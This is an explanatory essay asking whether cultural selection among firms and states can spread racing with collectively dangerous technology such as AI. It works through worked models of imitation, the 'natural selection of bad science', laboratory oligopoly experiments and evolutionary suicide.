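# Can cultural evolution favour collectively dangerous technology?

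## What would it mean for cultural evolution to favour a dangerous technology?

Cultural evolution is the study of how ideas, habits and institutions change as people learn them from one another. In *Cultural Evolution*, Mesoudi (2024) counts any information that people acquire socially as culture, including beliefs, skills, languages and the rules of institutions. Cultural change broadly resembles biological evolution in that the information varies, people pass it on, and some versions spread further than others. Mathematical theories of cultural evolution date from the 1980s, and researchers have since applied them to subjects including kayak design, food preparation, churches and business firms.

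Firms and states learn from one another too. They copy practices that seem to work, and firms and states that fall behind may shrink or disappear. A practice can spread this way for reasons that have little to do with whether it is good for everybody, although much of the research treats this process as a source of improvement. Suppose a firm cuts its testing time and takes customers from a more careful rival, but the cut makes a disaster more likely for both. If other firms copy the winner, or the careful rival goes bankrupt, hasty development becomes more common. It could keep spreading even if every firm in the industry would have preferred that nobody had started.

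### How a practice evolves

The spread of one safety routine among AI companies is a convenient example because it is recent and well documented. In 2023 ARC Evals, a research group later renamed METR, proposed that AI developers publish rules for testing their own models. Each developer would name in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and the precautions it would take if tests found them. Anthropic, an AI company, adopted the first such policy in September 2023. In its announcement, reproduced in part in *Anthropic’s Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). By December 2025 twelve companies had such policies, according to *Common Elements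 of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025). Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that many of these were modelled on Anthropic's.

A testing policy of this kind is a cultural variant, meaning a belief, practice, policy or design that others can learn. The twelve policies differ in content: all include measures against misuse of a released model, but METR found that only eight include conditions for halting development, and seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. The policies also spread between firms, since a rival can read a published policy and adapt it.

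Evidence of selection is weaker. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require similar ones. Five large developers issued fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). So copying, public promises and law all helped spread these policies, but none of this shows that firms with them grew faster than firms without them.

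Popularity alone is weak evidence of cultural selection. Lewens, in *Cultural Selection*, gives the example of an obvious way to press several computer keys at once, which might spread through a community only because each new user works it out alone. Lewens also shows that theorists define cultural selection differently. Some count any trait that people come to accept at a higher rate, which would include the keyboard trick, while others count only traits that win their holders more learners. For firms and states, a workable definition is that a variant spreads by cultural selection when it spreads because its holders survive, grow or attract imitators more than others do.

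That definition covers two routes, elimination and imitation. The economist Armen Alchian described elimination in a famous article. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, treated the economy as a mechanism that picks out survivors: firms that make profits persist, firms that make losses vanish, and their ways of working vanish with them. No firm has to learn anything. Under imitation the unsuccessful survive by changing, and the usual form is success-biased imitation, copying whoever appears to be doing best. It can work much faster, since nobody has to go bankrupt first, but it is also more prone to error. An observer who sees a rival prosper may not know which of its hundred practices was responsible. (Andrew Schmookler's parable of the tribes, a well-known argument about power among states, uses both routes.)

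Elimination leaves bankruptcies and conquests that a historian can count, while imitation leaves survivors that look alike. But survivors could also look alike because each responded separately to the same prices, laws and threats.

### Blind selection and deliberate choice

People and governments can also see where a process is heading and decide to stop it. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* (Richerson, Boyd and Efferson, 2024) builds its account of environmental damage on this point. It divides the forces of cultural change into blind ones, chiefly chance and natural selection, and "agentic" ones, in which people's decisions play an active part. Its example of blind selection is the settlement of the Pacific. Voyagers with better boats or navigation more often survived the crossing and passed on what they knew, so good designs could accumulate even if nobody understood why they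 worked. The agentic forces include invention, choosing whom to learn from, and collective decisions about rules.

On this view, policy-making is largely an attempt to keep blind selection from deciding outcomes. After two world wars, governments created the League of Nations and then the United Nations so that less would depend on military survival. The United Nations climate convention is a similar attempt to deal with climate change. Richerson and colleagues compare such efforts to plant or animal breeding, in which the breeder replaces natural selection with selection for a chosen end. They concede that results so far have been partial for war and inadequate for the climate.

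They also describe how people deliberately change rules. Somebody proposes a new rule and recruits supporters, while people who do well under the old rule, or fear the consequences of changing it, resist. The rule changes once supporters of the new one hold the balance of power, which is seldom the same as having a majority. Opinion may shift for years without effect, and then an institution may change quickly. On climate policy, they argue, most citizens favour action, but the fossil fuel industry and its supporters have enough power to limit it to small steps. The same obstacle could arise with any technology whose developers are rich or strategically important. The essay relies on examples and gives no estimate of how much cultural change each kind of force has caused.

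Imitation is hard to classify in this scheme. Richerson and colleagues class selective copying as agentic because the copier chooses. Yet a firm that copies the market leader may consider only who is ahead, and not what would happen if everyone did the same. Richerson and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they write that policy has to escape agentic forces "driven by narrow or short-term goals" as well as blind selection. For dangerous technology, it is more useful to distinguish deliberate choice, which takes the eventual consequences into account, from copying that considers only current success. The two often mix. Leaders choose to go to war, for instance, but not who wins, so the institutions that survive the war may be ones nobody chose.

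### Five conditions

A technology is collectively dangerous if developing it benefits the developer but adds to an expected harm that everyone shares, so that everyone is worse off if everyone develops it. This excludes products that harm only their maker's business, and risky technologies whose benefits would still exceed the harm if everyone built them. Racing means developing a risky capability faster, or with fewer precautions, to gain on rivals. Cultural selection favours racing only if five conditions hold at once.

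1. *Variation.* Developers differ in how fast or how carefully they work, and the differences last long enough to affect their fortunes. The condition would be false if all the rivals took much the same precautions, or if each changed its habits at random from one project to the next.

2. *Copying.* Racing carries over, either from one organisation to others or from one project to the next inside the same organisation. If racers did not keep up the habit, and firms that knew nothing of a rival's haste sped up just as much as firms that watched it closely, then common incentives would explain the pattern and copying would not.

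3. *Success that depends on the variation.* Racers have to do better because they race. Luck is a serious competitor here, since Richerson and colleagues point out that in small populations even harmful variants can become more common by chance, and the developers of an advanced technology may number a dozen or fewer. The condition fails if careful developers with similar money and talent survive, grow and attract imitators as often as hasty ones.

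4. *Harm that does not count against the racer.* The harm may fall on outsiders, or hit the racer and its rivals equally, or arrive long after the profits. Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, expect selection among companies to reward the acquisition of resources and energy "regardless of external or deferred impacts", because companies, unlike states, need not hold and maintain a territory. They derive this from theory and have not measured it. Accidents, lawsuits or lost customers that regularly cost racers more than their speed had earned them would show the condition to be false.

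5. *No stronger correction at a wider scale.* A law or treaty could cancel the advantage of racing. So could competition among larger groups, which theorists call cultural group selection, if groups that restrained their own racers outlasted the others. Waring and colleagues doubt that this second kind of correction can protect the whole planet, since there is no population of competing planets, though they note that governments did agree on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A regulator or agreement that in practice removed the gain from racing would show the condition to be false.

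When all five conditions hold, racing will tend to spread almost by definition, barring chance. People disagree about how often the conditions hold together, and for how long. Variation, copying and a link between practice and success could just as well spread caution. Anthropic hoped they would when it published its testing policy, and called this a "race to the top". Whether racing or caution spreads depends on who gets ahead, which depends heavily on whether causing harm sets a firm back and whether a higher authority corrects the outcome.

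### How this differs from a rational arms race

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, already has an explanation for ruinous races. Each side understands that everyone would be better off with restraint, but also that it would fall behind if it alone held back, so it knowingly races. Anthropic reasoned in much this way in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. According to Williams and Freund, the company argued that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead. This argument depends on foresight at every step.

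Selection can produce an outcome that nobody intends, understands or wants. Alchian designed his analysis of firms not to depend on motives or foresight, because he started from uncertainty about the future. A firm might skimp on testing out of greed, out of ignorance or because its founder dislikes paperwork. If skimping helps the firm survive, selection favours it whatever the reason.

The two explanations often predict the same behaviour, so they are hard to tell apart. In the most common mathematical model of selection, the replicator dynamics, a strategy becomes more common when it does better than average. Weirich notes in *Replicator Dynamics* that an evolutionarily stable strategy in that model corresponds to a stable Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. However, the standard model assumes a very large population, and this correspondence can fail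 to hold among a handful of rivals who all suffer the same harm.

Suppose there are five firms, and each one that races gains 5 units but imposes a loss of 2 on every firm, itself included. A firm that starts to race comes out 3 ahead, whatever the others do. When all five race, each gains 5 and loses 10, so each ends up 5 worse off than if none had raced. In this ordinary arms race, selection and self-interest both favour racing.

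If the private gain is 1 instead of 5, a firm that starts to race gains 1 but loses 2, so a foresighted and purely selfish firm would stay out. But its four rivals have lost 2 each and gained nothing, so the racer is now 1 unit ahead of them. If investors, customers or imitators reward whoever is ahead, racing spreads anyway, and once all five firms race, each is 9 units worse off than if none did. In general, suppose there are *n* firms, and each racer makes a private gain *b* and imposes a loss *c* on every firm, including itself. A selfish firm benefits from racing only if *b* is greater than *c*, but selection on relative standing favours racing whenever *b* is greater than zero. If every firm races, all are worse off whenever *b* is less than *n* times *c*.

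So *b* must lie between zero and *c* for selection to explain something that rational self-interest cannot. That range is narrower and odder than talk of evolutionary pressure tends to suggest. The explanation also assumes that firms survive by doing better than their rivals. If they survive by making an absolute profit, which was Alchian's test, a large enough shared loss could close the racer along with everybody else. And once a firm's owners can work out that *b* is less than *c*, they have a selfish reason to stop. But real harms are seldom this easy to calculate. A small yearly chance of catastrophe does not appear in anyone's accounts until the catastrophe happens, and until then the racer may look like the best-run firm in the industry.

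The difference also affects what might help. Explaining the danger does little to stop rivals who already understand it and race because they cannot trust each other. They need an enforceable agreement. Firms that copy a leader without thinking about the consequences might change course once they see them. Elimination is harder to prevent by persuasion, because a firm that understands the danger and holds back may still be driven out of business.

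### Can, often or must

Writers on this subject sometimes conflate claims of very different strength. The weakest is that selection *can* favour racing with a collectively dangerous technology. A consistent model and one or two convincing cases would establish this.

The claim that selection *often* favours dangerous technology is about frequency. A collection of disasters cannot support it, because disasters are more likely to be written about than cases where nothing went wrong. Supporting it requires a comparison that includes technologies that rivals could have raced to build but did not. It also requires a way to distinguish selection from foresighted rivalry, common incentives and luck, all of which can also produce many hasty competitors.

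The strongest claim is that competition *must* produce racing, whatever people know or decide. Lewens points out that even in biology, meeting the conditions for natural selection does not guarantee that complex adaptations will follow. The claim is even harder to defend for technology, because the people under selection can notice that selection and change the rules. One well-documented case of rivals who were able to race and stood to gain from it, but permanently held back, would refute the claim.

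## How can a practice spread when it harms the people who adopt it?

Racing can spread only if the harm it does fails to hold the racer back. Theorists of cultural evolution have found several ways that harmful practices can spread despite the harm, though mostly in settings far from advanced technology, such as schooling, folk medicine and academic research. They use the term "maladaptation" when a trait spreads or persists even though it harms its bearers or their group. The term has to be used carefully, because a practice can be harmful by one measure and beneficial by another. For example, a monk who keeps a vow of celibacy leaves no children, which is a loss in biological terms, though the monk may not see it as one.

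### Teachers, leaders and prestige

Genes pass from parents to children, so a gene that leaves its carriers with fewer children tends to disappear. Beliefs and habits also pass from teachers, priests and employers to people unrelated to them. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, Boyd and Richerson (1985) treated humans as having two systems of inheritance, one genetic and one cultural. In an early model, they drew hypothetical curves for the same trait, one for its genetic fitness (roughly, how many descendants its bearer leaves) and one for its cultural fitness (how many people learn from its bearer). The two curves need not peak at the same value of the trait.

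A habit can spread even if it leaves people with fewer children. Suppose each young person copies a parent with probability 0.6 and a teacher with probability 0.4. The habit, say long years of study, leaves people with 10 per cent fewer children but makes them 20 per cent more likely to become teachers. While the habit is rare, its share of the population changes each generation by a factor of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 1.02, so it grows by 2 per cent. In general, let *A* be the probability of copying a teacher, and let the habit cut family size by a fraction *s* and raise the chance of teaching by a fraction *t*. A rare habit spreads if *At* is greater than (1 − *A*)*s*. If people learned only from their parents, *A* would be zero and the habit would die out.

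Prestige can also help a harmful practice spread by creating a feedback loop. Learners can seldom measure success directly, so they copy people who show signs of it, such as lavish feasts. In the runaway process that Boyd and Richerson described, learners acquire both the display and a taste for it. Those with the strongest taste copy the most extravagant people, and pass on both an extravagant display and a stronger taste. The display and the taste can reinforce each other well past the point where the display indicates success, until it becomes too burdensome to grow further. Biologists explain the peacock's tail in much the same way. The harm falls on the people who display, because they gain followers but otherwise get back less than they spend.

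### Would natural selection remove a harmful capacity for culture?

Many biologists objected that culture should, on the whole, help people reproduce. Natural selection shaped the human brain, including its ability to learn from others, and would have weakened or destroyed that ability if it generally left people with fewer surviving children. Boyd and Richerson called this the argument from natural origins.

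Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, tested the argument on an imaginary animal called the snerdwump, which lives in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps investigate which behaviour currently works, which takes time or puts them in danger. Others avoid this by copying a member of the previous generation. In Rogers's numerical example, an animal that guesses has a fitness of 1 and one that investigates has a fitness of 1.1. A lone copier among investigators has a fitness of 1.2, because its information is only a generation old and it avoided the time or danger of investigating. But if every animal copied, none would check the environment, their information would become outdated, and fitness would fall back to 1. Copying therefore spreads until about 56 per cent of the animals copy, when copiers and investigators both have a fitness of 1.1, the same as the population had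 before copying evolved.

So selection can produce a capacity for culture that does its bearers no good on average, though Rogers's population ends up no worse off than before. The model also limits how far behaviour can stray from what the environment rewards, because the correlation between the two always stays above zero. In this example it is 0.5. Rogers left out several things that could make culture beneficial, including copying successful individuals and improving on what one has copied. Rogers also warned that the model is probably a poor guide to social behaviour, where the payoff depends on what others do, which would include arms races.

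A stronger reply is that people cannot acquire useful culture without also acquiring some that is harmful. Boyd and Richerson, in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, trace the ship's compass from the polished magnetite spoons of Chinese diviners, through floating needles and marked cards, to a liquid-filled instrument on gimbals. Each inventor contributed only a small part. People who refused to adopt anything they could not justify would lose most of what earlier generations had worked out. People therefore have to take most local customs on trust, and they pick up harmful beliefs as well. Natural selection could make people somewhat less credulous, but on this account it could not remove the risk without also removing the benefit. The argument is persuasive, though it doesn't indicate how much harmful culture to expect.

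### Remedies that spread because they fail

In medicine, a remedy's failure can help it spread. *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* (Tanaka, Kendal and Laland, 2009) models sick people who try a remedy in view of others. Observers adopt remedies in proportion to how often they see them used, without judging whether they work. Patients do judge the remedy they are using, and the longer they take to recover, the more likely they are to give it up.

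Tanaka and colleagues assumed that an illness normally lasts two months and that a patient converts one person for each month of visible treatment. A remedy that halves the illness is visible for one month, so each patient converts one person, just enough to replace the patient who has stopped using it. A useless remedy could be visible for two months. It still spreads if disappointed patients drop it after six weeks on average, since each converts one and a half people, but it dies out if they drop it after three weeks, since each converts fewer than one. A remedy that prolongs the illness can spread most where patients are very persistent, perhaps because custom favours the treatment or because it took effort to learn.

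The advantage of bad remedies shrinks when people keep displaying a treatment after they recover, or when the illness keeps returning, because an effective remedy then gets more chances to be adopted. The advantage also depends on observers being poor judges of whether a treatment works. Tanaka and colleagues think this assumption fits medicine, where patients often recover anyway and nobody can be sure that two people have the same complaint. They think it fits technology much less well, because a higher yield or a better product is easy to see. This is a fair reason not to expect useless machines to spread like useless medicines, but it applies only to the qualities people can see. A buyer can see that a product works well but may be unable to see how likely it is to cause a disaster.

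The model's support comes mostly from examples. Owners in many countries, for instance, still burn lame horses' legs, an ancient practice that trials have found useless. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (2014) offers one rival explanation, which is that reports of how well treatments work are distorted. It also calls bad medicine an anomaly, on the grounds that what people learn from one another is generally reliable in other areas of life.

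### The natural selection of bad science

The closest model to competition between firms concerns university laboratories. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) asked why statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists, has stayed low. Methodologists have complained since 1962 that studies in psychology are too small. Yet 44 reviews of power in the social and behavioural sciences, published over five decades, showed that studies had on average a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, with no sign of improvement. Scientists might knowingly run small studies to publish more, or honest scientists whose training happened to favour quick, publishable work might get more of the jobs and train more of the next generation. Smaldino and McElreath conceded that the data could not show which explanation was right, and built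 a model to test whether the second process could work without any scheming.

The model has 100 laboratories. Each has three characteristics that a new laboratory inherits, with small random changes, from the one that trained its founder. *Power* is the chance of getting a positive result when a hypothesis is true. *Effort* is the care taken to avoid false positives, on a scale from 1 to 100. The *replication rate* is the share of a laboratory's studies that repeat published work. Effort takes time, so a laboratory with effort *e* starts a study in each period with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. If its power is *W*, its false-positive rate is *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*). All the laboratories begin with power of 0.8 and effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

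In the simulation, one new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals accept every positive finding on a new hypothesis and no negative ones, and each publication earns credit. At the end of each period, the program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest of them. It then draws ten again, and the one with the most accumulated credit among them founds a new laboratory. No laboratory cheats or changes its methods in response to incentives.

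With power held constant, effort fell towards its minimum because laboratories that put in less effort published more. By the model's equations, a laboratory at the starting level of effort begins a study in 62.5 per cent of periods, and 12.5 per cent of its tests of new hypotheses come out positive. At the minimum, it begins a study in every period, and 68 per cent come out positive. It therefore publishes almost nine times as many findings, but the share of them that are false rises from 36 to 88 per cent. The laboratory does better on the only measure that affects its survival, while science as a whole and anyone who relies on its findings are worse off.

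Replication exposes false findings, but it did not stop effort from collapsing in Smaldino and McElreath's model, even under conditions that favoured it. Journals accepted every replication, and each earned half the credit of a new finding. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had gained. Fixing the share of replications at half of all studies slowed the decline, but effort still fell to the same level.

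To see why, they compared careful and careless laboratories in a simpler version without inheritance. With enough replication, the careful laboratories did better on average, but a few careless ones escaped detection by luck and had the highest scores. In the full model, the founder of each new laboratory came from the best of ten, so which practices spread depended more on these lucky few than on the average. Similarly, in a technology race, heavy penalties for accidents may make haste unprofitable on average and still not stop it spreading, if investors and imitators look only at the most successful firms and those are hasty ones that were lucky enough to avoid the penalties.

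Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its published description and found a coding error in the original. The program had ignored each laboratory's replication rate, so selection could not act on it. In the corrected version, replication rises to nearly 100 per cent of all studies, because careless replications are guaranteed publication, then falls once careless new research becomes more rewarding. Effort still declines. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledged the mistake in a 2023 correction and kept their conclusions.

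They wrote that existing incentives "necessarily" degrade research, but this is a stronger claim than their model supports. In the model, success depends only on publications, and they accept that some disciplines also reward quality, perhaps enough to offset the pressure. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed the assumptions by letting laboratories spend effort on theory to pick hypotheses more likely to be true. They found that better science could then evolve despite the pressure to publish. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) concluded in *Open science and modified funding lotteries* that reforms to publishing and funding can slow the decline even while quantity is still rewarded.

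### Evolutionary traps

Ecologists have a different account of self-harm, which does not require a rival. In an evolutionary trap, an animal prefers behaviour that lowers its chances of survival or reproduction because its environment has changed but its preferences have not. For example, seabirds eat floating plastic because it resembles the plankton that fed their ancestors.

Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of the polycrisis*, applied the idea to humanity as a whole, with human well-being as the measure of harm. They counted a development as a trap if it began as useful, showed or threatened harm worldwide, and had some mechanism that made it hard to escape. They identified 14 traps, including climate change, overconsumption and misinformation. They judged that 12 could already be in the final "trapping" phase, though four of those might still be in an earlier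 phase, when the damage is hard to notice. One of the eight clearer cases is "existential technology", meaning weapons of mass destruction that arms races produce and that are hard to uninvent. They placed autonomous technology, such as artificial intelligence and robotics, in an earlier phase but saw it growing.

These are expert judgements from work done between 2020 and 2022 at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, a research institute. First, 28 employees answered a questionnaire. Ten of the paper's authors proposed candidate traps, and participants in two half-day workshops, one of eight people and one of 14, refined the list. Three of the authors then rated each trap's progress, drawing on data, published research and their colleagues' opinions. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues call the result a first step and invite scrutiny.

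The figure of 12 out of 14 therefore cannot show how often useful technologies turn into traps. The group was looking for traps, and a development could qualify even if its harm was only predicted. Nobody compiled a comparison list of technologies that looked threatening but turned out well, and no outside panel repeated the ratings. The label also fits arms races rather loosely, because a seabird that eats plastic mistakes it for food, while a government that builds a terrible weapon may understand quite well what it is and fear its rival more.

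### From people to firms and states

Some of these mechanisms depend on peculiarities of individual learners. A firm has no children, so there is no conflict between its genetic and its cultural success. The argument from natural origins gives no reassurance about firms, because commercial practices change far faster than genes. An ineffective remedy can spread because patients stay ill and advertise it for longer, but a company does not usually attract customers by persisting with a failing method. Runaway prestige might occur among executives who copy whatever admired companies show off, but the taste would have to grow along with the display, and a firm that has to meet its payroll will eventually run out of money for display.

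As in the work on teachers, a practice can stay in circulation after the organisation that used it is eliminated. Engineers leave a bankrupt company and take its habits to the next one, much as students carry a laboratory's methods with them. Safety precautions are also hard to judge, as treatments are. From outside, a company that took great care and had no accident looks just like one that took no care and was lucky, so rivals have little reason to copy the careful company.

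The laboratory model transfers best, because it needs only competing organisations, habits that persist, and a measure of success that omits the harm. Firms compete for revenue and states for military strength, and neither measure has to include a risk imposed on everybody. But the model ran for a million periods, about 10,000 times the expected life of a laboratory, with 100 competitors. In an industry with a dozen firms and a decade of history, selection has had far less time to act, and chance has more influence. Smaldino and McElreath note that imitation could speed up the process. Among states, practices would have to spread mostly by imitation, because states seldom disappear and seldom found new states similar to themselves.

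## Can selection lead a whole population to ruin?

Racing could spread among the five firms in the earlier example because a loss that falls equally on everyone does not change who is ahead. Those firms were certain to lose money every year, and their owners could have seen the loss in their accounts. The worst harms from a dangerous technology probably have a low chance of happening in any one year but are enormous when they do, and copying is even less likely to prevent those.

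### Ten actors and a shared catastrophe

Suppose that ten actors, which could be firms or states, each decide whether to race. Each racer gains 1 unit a year but adds a 1 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophe in which every one of the ten would lose 150 units. A lone racer therefore gains 1 unit but takes on an expected loss of 1.5. If the other nine are already racing, a tenth racer adds slightly less risk, because the others might have caused the catastrophe that year anyway, but racing still adds about 1.37 to its own expected loss. A selfish actor that can work this out therefore abstains, whatever the others do.

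However, abstainers bear the same risk and gain nothing. In a quiet year, a racer ends up with 1 and an abstainer with 0. In a year with a catastrophe, they end up with −149 and −150. The racer is 1 unit ahead either way, so if actors copy whoever did best last year, racing spreads.

Once all ten race, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent, and the chance of getting through ten years without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Each actor gains 1 a year and has an expected loss of about 14.3. If nobody had raced, each would have had no gain and no expected loss.

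A catastrophe would probably not interrupt the spread either. If one actor starts to race and one abstainer switches at the end of each year, all ten are racing after nine years. The chance that no catastrophe occurs in that time is 0.99⁴⁵, or about 64 per cent, so more often than not the last abstainer would switch after nine years in which racing had apparently harmed no one.

### Accidents that hurt only the racer

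Racing usually carries private risks too, such as a failed product or an explosion at the racer's own plant. Suppose each racer also has a yearly probability *p* of an accident in which it loses 100 units and nobody else loses anything. Its average lead over the abstainers falls from 1 unit a year to 1 − 100*p*, so racers do worse on average once *p* exceeds 1 per cent. At 2 per cent, they do worse by 1 unit a year, and racing would die out if imitators could see the averages.

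They see a short run of results. With five racers and five abstainers, and a 2 per cent chance each year that a given racer has an accident, no racer has an accident in about nine years out of ten, and in those years every racer beats every abstainer. Someone who compared the two groups over ten years would still have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no accident. Someone who copied the single actor with the best ten-year record would almost always copy a racer, since an abstainer could have the best record only if all five racers had at least one accident, which would happen in about one decade in 5,000. The lucky careless laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's model prospered for much the same reason.

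Accidents could counteract imitation by eliminating racers. If an accident puts a racer out of business for good, 2 per cent of racers disappear each year, but racing declines only if accidents remove racers faster than copying creates them. An insurer with records from hundreds of firms could estimate this private risk and charge for it. Nobody can do this for the shared catastrophe, because the ten actors have only one history between them, and before the first catastrophe it has no examples from which to estimate the risk.

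### Relative success in small populations

The ten actors illustrate a more general result about small populations. In biology, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everybody uses it, a rare alternative cannot do better and spread. John Maynard Smith's standard version assumes an infinite population. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended it to finite ones. According to *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013), a strategy meets Schaffer's condition for strict stability if anyone who departs from it earns less than those who keep to it. The deviator may well earn more than it did before, but its strategy still won't spread if the others gain even more from its departure.

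Conversely, an actor can get ahead by hurting itself, as long as it hurts its rivals more. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend, in *Imitation of Successful Behaviour in Cournot Markets*, trace this idea of "spite" to a 1970 paper by the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, used it against the economist Milton Friedman's conjecture that profit maximisation fairly summarises what a firm must do to survive. Schaffer showed that this is not generally true of firms large enough to influence the market. A firm that gives up some profit lowers its own chance of survival, but it may lower its competitors' chances further and so outlast them.

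A market in which three firms sell the same product shows how this works. The product costs nothing to make, and its price is 120 minus the firms' total output. The firms would do best by agreeing to make 20 units each, which would earn each of them a profit of 1,200. Without an agreement, self-interest leads them to the Nash equilibrium, where each makes 30 units and earns 900.

Now one firm raises its output to 36. The price falls from 30 to 24, which lowers the firm's own profit to 864 but lowers its rivals' profits to 720, so it becomes the most successful firm in the market. If the others copy it, all three earn 432. If one of them then raises its output to 40, it earns 320 while the others earn 288, and they copy it again. When all three make 40, the price is zero and nobody earns anything. A firm that cut back to 36 would earn 144, but its rivals would earn 160, so they would not copy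 it.

The economist Fernando Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that this happens generally in markets of this kind if the firms are alike, copy the output of whichever firm earned most in the last period, and occasionally choose an output at random. As the random choices become rarer, the firms spend almost all their time at the "competitive" output, where the price equals the cost of making one more unit. This harms the firms, but their customers get cheap goods, so economists usually regard the outcome as a success.

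The same logic applies to activities with worse results. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, generalised the proof to games in which an actor's payoff depends on its own action and on some total of everyone's actions. The main condition is that an actor who prefers a higher action to a lower one would still prefer it if the total were smaller. The games include the overuse of a common resource, such as a fishery, and contests in which rivals spend money to win a prize. In all of them, imitators end up behaving as if their own contribution to the total made no difference. The racers among the ten actors do the same, since each treats the overall danger as given and takes its extra unit. Schipper also notes that a single suitable deviation can set off the change, so it can happen quickly. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*,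 applied Schaffer's concept to small groups of countries and found that the preferences it favours lead countries to reject some peaceful settlements that they would accept in a Nash equilibrium.

### Laboratory tests

Economists have tested the theory by paying students to run imaginary firms, with mixed results.

Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, began by finding a weakness in the theory. A firm with slightly lower fixed costs than the others can raise or lower its output a little and still earn the most, so the others copy its output even though that is not the reason for its success. Over time, the firms can drift to any common level of output. If the leader in a technology race happened to be cautious, its rivals might likewise copy its caution, even if it led because it had more money or talent.

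Apesteguia and colleagues put 45 students in groups of three for 60 rounds, in a market like the one above. Nobody knew how profits were calculated, but after each round everyone saw what the other two had produced and earned. In some groups, one firm received a hidden bonus of 50 points a round. Average output was 34.1 without the bonus and 34.7 with it, well above the 30 that self-interested firms would produce in equilibrium, and profits were about 40 per cent below the equilibrium level in both cases. The most common choice was 40, and when all three firms choose 40, none of them earns anything.

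It also matters whom people copy. *Imitation* (Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler, 2003) reports an experiment in which 162 students played a similar game in populations of nine, which the experimenters divided into new groups of three each round. Students who could see only their direct opponents' results produced 33.0 on average. Those who could see only people in the same position in other groups produced 30.3, close to the equilibrium, and those who could see both produced 31.7. The theory predicts this order, because a firm that overproduces does better than the rivals it has just hurt but worse than firms in other markets where nobody has overproduced. People have no such outside comparison when a technology endangers the whole world.

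The theory did worse in Barcelona, where Bosch-Domènech and Vriend ran markets of two or three firms for 22 rounds. They expected people to imitate more when a problem was harder, so they gave some students a convenient table of profits and gave others jumbled information, a one-minute limit and a display that marked the most profitable choice with asterisks. In the two-firm markets, the equilibrium output was 20 and the competitive level was 30. Output rose from about 18 in the easier version to 22 or 23 in the harder ones, but it never approached the competitive level or showed any trend towards it. Imitation was no more common in the harder versions, and confusion explained the results better than imitation did.

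They also ran a control session with 18 students, who had the convenient table but were paid for rank. In each round the firm with the higher profit won a fixed prize, the other got nothing, and ties split the prize. In the last two rounds, all 18 chose the competitive output. These students understood the market and were not blindly copying anyone, but they destroyed their firms' profits because the experimenters paid them to come first. This suggests that investors or governments who reward relative standing could produce the same result without any imitation.

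Friedman and colleagues reported a more hopeful finding. They suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon, so they shortened each round to four seconds and had 72 students play 1,200 of them. For the first 50 rounds, the firms competed as fiercely as the theory predicts. In two-firm markets, median output was 4.5, between the equilibrium of 3 and the competitive level of 6. It then fell below the equilibrium, reaching 0.28 in the last 400 rounds, close to the 0.1 that maximises the two firms' joint profit. Output in three-firm markets also fell below the equilibrium towards cooperation, but less far.

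The students came to cooperate after they stopped copying the most profitable firm and began to match what the others were producing, while tending to continue any change that had raised their own profits. Most of them never learned what their best reply to a rival would be. Matching made cooperation fairly safe, because rivals soon matched any increase in a firm's output and also followed its cuts.

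This escape seems to depend on having very few rivals. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, repeated the long experiment with two firms and with four. Three of the six two-firm markets sustained the highest joint profit, and the other three settled near the equilibrium. None of the six four-firm markets became permanently cooperative. Their output fell for about 600 rounds and then stopped falling, with average output still above the equilibrium.

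Firms and governments can talk to one another, but the students could not, so these experiments may understate how well people cooperate. But the students who escaped had first suffered hundreds of small losses from competing, none of which ended the game, and ten actors facing a rare catastrophe would not get that practice.

### Evolutionary suicide

In the extreme case, selection within a population favours traits that drive the whole population to extinction. Biologists call this evolutionary suicide. Hin and de Roos (2019), in *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, describe it as a population adapting its way across a discontinuous change in its equilibrium. This means that as the trait gradually changes, the population persists until the trait reaches a threshold, just beyond which no population can survive.

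Selection can drive the population to extinction because the collapse is sudden. The population is still large as it nears the threshold, so a variant can benefit from the presence of many others right up to the collapse. If numbers instead fell smoothly to zero as the trait changed, the few individuals left near the limit would live in an almost empty habitat. A variant just beyond the limit could not maintain its numbers even there, so it could not spread, and selection would stop short of extinction.

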